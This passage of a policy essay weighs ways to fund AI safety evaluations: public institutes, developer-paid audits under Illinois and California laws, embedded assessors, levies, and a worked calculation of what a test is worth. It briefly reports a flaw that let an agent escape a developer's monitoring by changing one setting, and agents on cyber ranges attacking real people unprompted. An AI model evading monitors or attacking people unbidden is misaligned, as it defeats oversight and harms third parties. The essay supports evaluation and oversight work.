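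Governments have conflicts of interest too, since a minister who wants AI companies to invest in the country may not welcome a bad result. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could cost them access to a developer's next model. This applies to AISI as well, because developers give it access voluntarily. Public salaries remove the pressure that comes from being paid by developers, but only a legal right of access would remove the pressure to avoid findings that put access at risk.

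Classified knowledge matters because a tester who knows why a hostile state's weapons programme failed can check whether a model would solve that particular problem, while a private tester would have to guess. However, most evaluations don't require classified knowledge, and a government can give contractors security clearance. The premise is therefore hard to dispute, but it justifies only a few specialists with a secure facility, not a large institute.

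Scores from different testers are hard to compare because the testers' choices affect the results. If one company's auditor allows a model 2.5 million tokens and another's allows 50 million, nobody can tell from the scores which model is more dangerous. A shared standard might solve this without having one tester evaluate every model, much as different accounting firms apply the same rules. Brundage and colleagues favour a market of private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed.

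A market of private auditors may work once the methods are stable. For now, small changes in method can greatly alter the results, so the cleanest comparison comes from one team running the same test on every model. A second team should repeat some of the tests, because a single tester could make the same mistake with every company. Even with private auditors, someone has to write the standard and keep it up to date, and no auditor has much reason to pay for work that its competitors can use for free.

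None of these premises requires the money to come from general taxation. A government could choose the tests and send developers the bill.

### Audits that developers pay for

Developer-paid audits have advantages. The company that creates a risk pays to have it checked, the total audit budget grows with the number of companies, and private firms can offer salaries that public bodies can't match. Investors already rely on company accounts checked by auditors whom the company pays.

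Illinois has the strictest law of this kind. The text of SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeated violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same rules on independence and payment.

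The law firm Akerman compares the Act to federal securities law, because the Act doesn't let the state say which models are good or bad. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own protocols. This is a serious limitation, because a company could pass an honest audit by following vague protocols. All twelve company safety frameworks that researchers scored in 2025 got less than 25 percent for defining how much risk the company would accept.

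California took a different approach with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom's administration completed on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Companies do not have to hire these auditors, but a company that does may pay them market rates to assess it, again provided that the fee does not depend on the result. As an incentive, the law makes an audit that follows a recognised standard relevant, but not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from a model.

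According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the law would have set up a state commission to publish both minimum standards and more demanding safety standards. The final law has no such commission. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework", which is fair as long as readers know that using the framework is optional.

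The second law regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the state must open a public register by 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they audit it, and anyone can report misconduct. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency estimated an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. At that cost, California would spend the equivalent of half to all of CAISI's annual budget on supervising auditors rather than testing models.

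The White House accord is looser than any of these laws. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it establishes neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its requirement that each company work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording doesn't specify who chooses or pays the auditor, so the company probably decides both. The accord's best feature is that auditors report to an independent committee of the company's board, which makes it harder for managers to hide a bad result.

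In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads the audit firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so it could gain from stricter rules on who may do this work, but the question is a good one. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors who compete for developers' contracts will approve whatever they see. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its standards would need final government approval. Such a body would cost much less than testing every model and would make the privately paid audits more trustworthy.

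### Assessors inside companies, levies and private funds

An assessor who works inside a company can find problems that are invisible from outside. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, one flaw METR found was that the monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and that changing a single setting removed the label. An agent could have changed the setting to escape monitoring, and a tester with only the public interface could hardly have discovered the flaw.

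The second such assessment, at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, lasted six days. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could not query the model involved or directly access data about the infrastructure. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The evaluator would control the report's text, and the developer could redact sensitive information but not bad news. They also recommend that evaluators avoid significant commercial ties and payments that depend on the outcome. As long as developers choose when assessments happen, they may invite evaluators mainly when they expect a good result.

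The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, so the plant's owner can't choose a more lenient inspector. A government could do the same at AI companies, but it would have to find enough assessors. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. Placing three resident assessors at each of five companies would take 15 of them, and more would be needed to replace assessors before they grew too close to the companies.

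An industry levy would make developers pay without letting them choose the tester. Illinois already has a small one, since SB 315 requires large developers to share the state's costs of administering the Act, but that money doesn't fund tests. A broader levy of 0.1 percent on a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million, twice CAISI's annual budget. Developers would probably lobby over how the government spent it, and a company with no business in the country would pay nothing even if people there downloaded its models.

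Insurers could also fund evaluations because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, they have a strong financial interest in accurate estimates of risk. But an insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million has little reason to find out whether a disaster would cost $200 million or $20 billion, and no reason to study harms that nobody has insured. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence on alternative payment models too thin to recommend one.

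Philanthropists and developers can also pool their money in a fund, which needs no legislation. The best-known example, the AI Safety Fund, started in late 2023 with more than $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants, chosen from over 100 proposals and worth more than $5 million in total. The funded projects include tests of whether AI agents could carry out steps towards large-scale harm and a comparison of people's performance in cybersecurity with and without AI. Judging by their titles, none of the projects studies how chatbots affect their users' health, work or opinions.

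The fund's original manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has run the fund since then. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles. These projects may well be excellent, but companies whose models need testing now run the organisation that decides which tests to support.

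| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, within legal limits | The developer |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit; the state designates qualified auditors | The developer may pay |
| California AB 1405 | The client, from a state register | The client; auditors pay a registration fee |
| White House accord | Probably the developer | Probably the developer |
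| Embedded assessment | The developer, by agreement with the evaluator | Depends on the agreement; Anthropic pays Accenture |
| Industry levy | A public or independent body | All developers, by a formula |
| AI Safety Fund | The Frontier Model Forum | Developers and philanthropies |
| Public institute | The government | Taxpayers |

Developers choose the evaluator in most of these arrangements. That is acceptable for checking whether a company follows its own procedures, especially if someone supervises the auditors, but much less suitable for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. A levy spent by a public body would meet the taxpayers' objection without letting the companies choose the tests. Until a country has such a levy, general taxation is the only dependable way to fund tests that developers would rather avoid.

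### Four views on priorities

Even a generous budget can't cover everything, and people who agree on public funding disagree about what to test first.

Some would first fund evaluations of misuse that threatens national security. They argue that a handful of criminals or one hostile state could engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid and kill many people at once, which no later policy could undo. They also say that only governments have the intelligence needed to know what such attackers want, and that open-weight models make abilities available to everyone a few months after they appear in the best closed models. The lack of attacks so far doesn't reassure them, because the first one might be the disaster they want to prevent.

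Those who put misalignment first argue that every other protection depends on the model doing what its developers intend. Charnock and colleagues consider the risks from developers' own use of AI a high priority because they can arise unexpectedly. Developers increasingly give their most capable models safety-critical tasks and parts of AI research. If a model sabotages that research, people may lose the means to discover it. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to judge whether today's alignment methods will still work on models three, six and twelve months from now, which tests of finished models can't show.

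People who put existing harms first argue that a teenager who depends on a companion app, or a claimant whom a faulty system rejects, is already a victim, whatever happens later. They object that speculative disasters attract money while the people already affected struggle to get attention, and that those people often had no say in how companies use AI. They add that the work is urgent because nobody can go back and measure how people lived before they started using chatbots.

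The fourth group wants better measurement first, because bad tests can make work on any of the other priorities worthless. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most AI-specific risk management standards predate frontier AI. They warn that new initiatives may rest on flawed assumptions about the state of the field and duplicate one another's work.

However, their own classification shows the limits of this view. It separates problems that lack a scientific consensus, practices that conflict with established risk management, and failures to apply methods experts already agree on. Measurement research helps most where consensus is lacking. When a company ignores a sound method, regulation would help more than further research.

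### AISI's remit as a test case

The British government appeared to choose between these views in February 2025. It renamed its institute to signal a focus on security, apparently with less attention to subjects such as algorithmic bias.

AISI continued to work on all four priorities after this nominal victory for the people who put national security first. It built cyber ranges and studied fraud, but it also tested whether models sabotage safety research, measured how well chatbots persuade voters, and investigated how token limits and cheating distort test results. Its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, funds work on making models behave as intended.

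One reason is that the categories overlap. In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which is typical misuse research, when agents attacked real people without being instructed to. The runs produced some of the best evidence of misalignment so far. If an institute had funded only misalignment tests, it might not have had a range in which this could happen. An institute concerned only with misuse might have treated the attacks as a security fault and investigated no further.

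The new remit probably did more harm to subjects with no obvious connection to security. Research on persuasion fits the remit, because a foreign state could use a model to influence an election. A study of whether a model gives worse advice to speakers of Welsh or Urdu is much harder to justify as security work, even if the problem affects more people.

There is a good argument for this division of labour. Specialists in biological weapons are unlikely to be good at studying discrimination, and a broad remit gives officials an excuse to do a little of everything. But the argument holds only if another body has the money and access to study what AISI leaves out. A regulator of discrimination or data protection may know the law but have no staff who can test a frontier model. Governments that narrow an institute's remit should therefore name the body that will take over the subjects it drops,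 and give that body a budget.

### What a test is worth

Supporters of all four views can use the same method to estimate what a test is worth. They compare the expected cost of the best decision with and without the test.

Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody acts, the loss is 1,000. Safeguards remove the danger completely and cost 50. The numbers are invented, and the unit could be millions of pounds.

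If no one tests the model, releasing it without safeguards has an expected cost of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Safeguards cost 50 whether or not the model is dangerous, so buying them is always the best decision.

Now suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning that it flags 90 percent of dangerous models, and a specificity of 80 percent, meaning that it clears 80 percent of harmless ones. It flags a model with probability

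0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27

If the decision-maker buys safeguards only after a flag, their expected cost is 0.27 × 50 = 13.5. The probability that the model is dangerous and the test misses it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which adds an expected loss of 10. The total is 23.5, so the test is worth up to 50 − 23.5 = 26.5.

If the sensitivity is only 50 percent, the test misses half of the dangerous models.

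| Policy | Expected cost of safeguards | Expected loss from harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy safeguards | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always buy safeguards | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Follow the test with 90 percent sensitivity | 13.5 | 10 | 23.5 |
| Follow the test with 50 percent sensitivity | 11.5 | 50 | 61.5 |

Following the weaker test is worse than always buying safeguards. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.05 ÷ 0.77, or about 6.5 percent. Safeguards are worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5 percent. A sensible decision-maker would therefore buy them whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. With the same specificity, a test needs a sensitivity above about 62 percent to be worth anything.

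A test is useful for a decision only if its result could change that decision. Even a perfect test has no value for a release decision if the company has already released the model or will add the same safeguards whatever the result.

The better test saves money by making most of the safeguards unnecessary, but it also raises the expected harm from 0 to 10. This trade becomes less attractive as the possible loss grows. If a missed danger caused a loss of 3,650 instead of 1,000, even the test with 90 percent sensitivity would be worth nothing, because buying safeguards every time would be just as good. Severity alone is therefore a poor reason to fund a test, and when the possible loss is very large, it may be better to spend the money on safeguards.

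### Why a developer would spend too little

The calculation changes if the developer decides and bears only part of the loss. Suppose a disaster would cost the developer 200 and everyone else 800. Without a test, the developer expects to lose 0.1 × 200 = 20, which is less than the safeguards would cost, so it releases the model without them. The expected cost to society, including the developer, is 100.

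With the better test, a flag raises the chance of danger to one in three and the developer's expected loss to about 67, so the developer buys safeguards. The developer's expected cost falls from 20 to 13.5 + 0.01 × 200 = 15.5, and society's falls from 100 to 23.5.

The test is worth 76.5 to society but only 4.5 to the developer. If it costs 30, the developer won't pay for it, although it is worth more than twice that to society. This is the strongest argument for public money, and it holds even if the developer is honest. But it assumes that the developer will respond to the result. If the developer's share of the loss were only 100, its expected loss after a flag would be about 33, and it would still not buy safeguards. A public body would then need the power to require them.

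### Criteria for choosing between proposals

Five criteria follow from this, though secrecy depends less on the arithmetic than on who can safely do the work.

- **Severity:** how much harm the test could help to prevent, allowing for how likely the harm is.
- **Neglect by industry:** whether anyone would pay for a trustworthy version without public money.
- **Effect on a decision:** whether someone would act differently after a different result.
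- **Useful life:** how many decisions the test can inform before it goes out of date.
- **Need for secrecy:** whether publishing the tasks or results could itself make harm more likely, which favours a public body or a vetted contractor.

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and a funder could reasonably change several of them.

| Evaluation | Severity | Neglect by industry | Effect on a decision | Useful life | Need for secrecy |
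|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological uplift trials | Very high | Medium: developers and philanthropies paid for the largest | Low for a single release, higher for long-term policy | Short, unless the trial shows which cheap tests to trust | High |
| Cyber ranges | High | Medium: developers run their own tests | High: companies can restrict a model and defenders can patch | Medium: the best models may solve a range at once | Medium |
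| Misalignment tests | Possibly very high | Medium: developers test, but outsiders see little of internal use | High if the test comes before internal use | Short for fixed scenarios | Medium: developers could train on published ones |
| Societal impact studies | Moderate for most people, severe for some | High | Medium: depends on a pending law or design change | Long | Low, apart from personal data |
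| Measurement research | Depends on the tests it improves | High for shared methods | Indirect | Long | Usually low |

People who put national security first would rate uplift trials higher for effect on a decision, because governments also decide how strictly to control laboratory supplies or how many vaccines to stockpile, and a trial that comes too late for one model can still inform those choices. The same people would probably rate most societal impact studies lower for severity, but not research on foreign manipulation of elections.

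People most worried about misalignment would rate tests for it highest on severity and treat the incidents of 2026 as early warnings. They would also value a cyber range more if testers recorded what agents did without being asked, as well as whether the agents completed the attack.

Someone who puts existing harms first would object to the whole severity column. A moderate harm that is certainly happening to a million people can outweigh a catastrophe with a tiny probability, so they would rate societal impact studies at least as high as uplift trials. Supporters of better measurement would lower every rating for effect on a decision until testers could state their tests' error rates. This matters most for misalignment tests, because models may recognise them. In the invented example, research that raised a test's sensitivity from 50 to 90 percent would turn a worthless test into one worth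 26.5 per decision.

Evidence can settle some of these disagreements, such as how often a test misses a dangerous model or whether ministers have used past results. No experiment can determine how much weight a small chance of mass death deserves against widespread loneliness. Elected politicians should decide that openly instead of leaving it to the people who run an institute.

Based on the ratings in the table, cyber ranges with active defenders have the strongest case for new funding, especially if the same runs also test for misalignment. Baseline surveys for societal impact studies should start at the same time because they are fairly cheap and cannot be done later. An uplift trial is worth its high price mainly if it tests several models and checks which cheaper tests predict its results. Each programme could set aside a fixed share of its budget for measurement research, since researchers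 who work alongside testers are more likely to solve problems the testers have.

Before it settles any of the larger disputes, a public body can require every applicant to name the decision that the evaluation will inform, who will make it, when they need the result, and what result would change that person's mind. For a long-term study, the decision may be several years away. An applicant who can't name a decision may still have a good research project, but should apply for a research grant instead.
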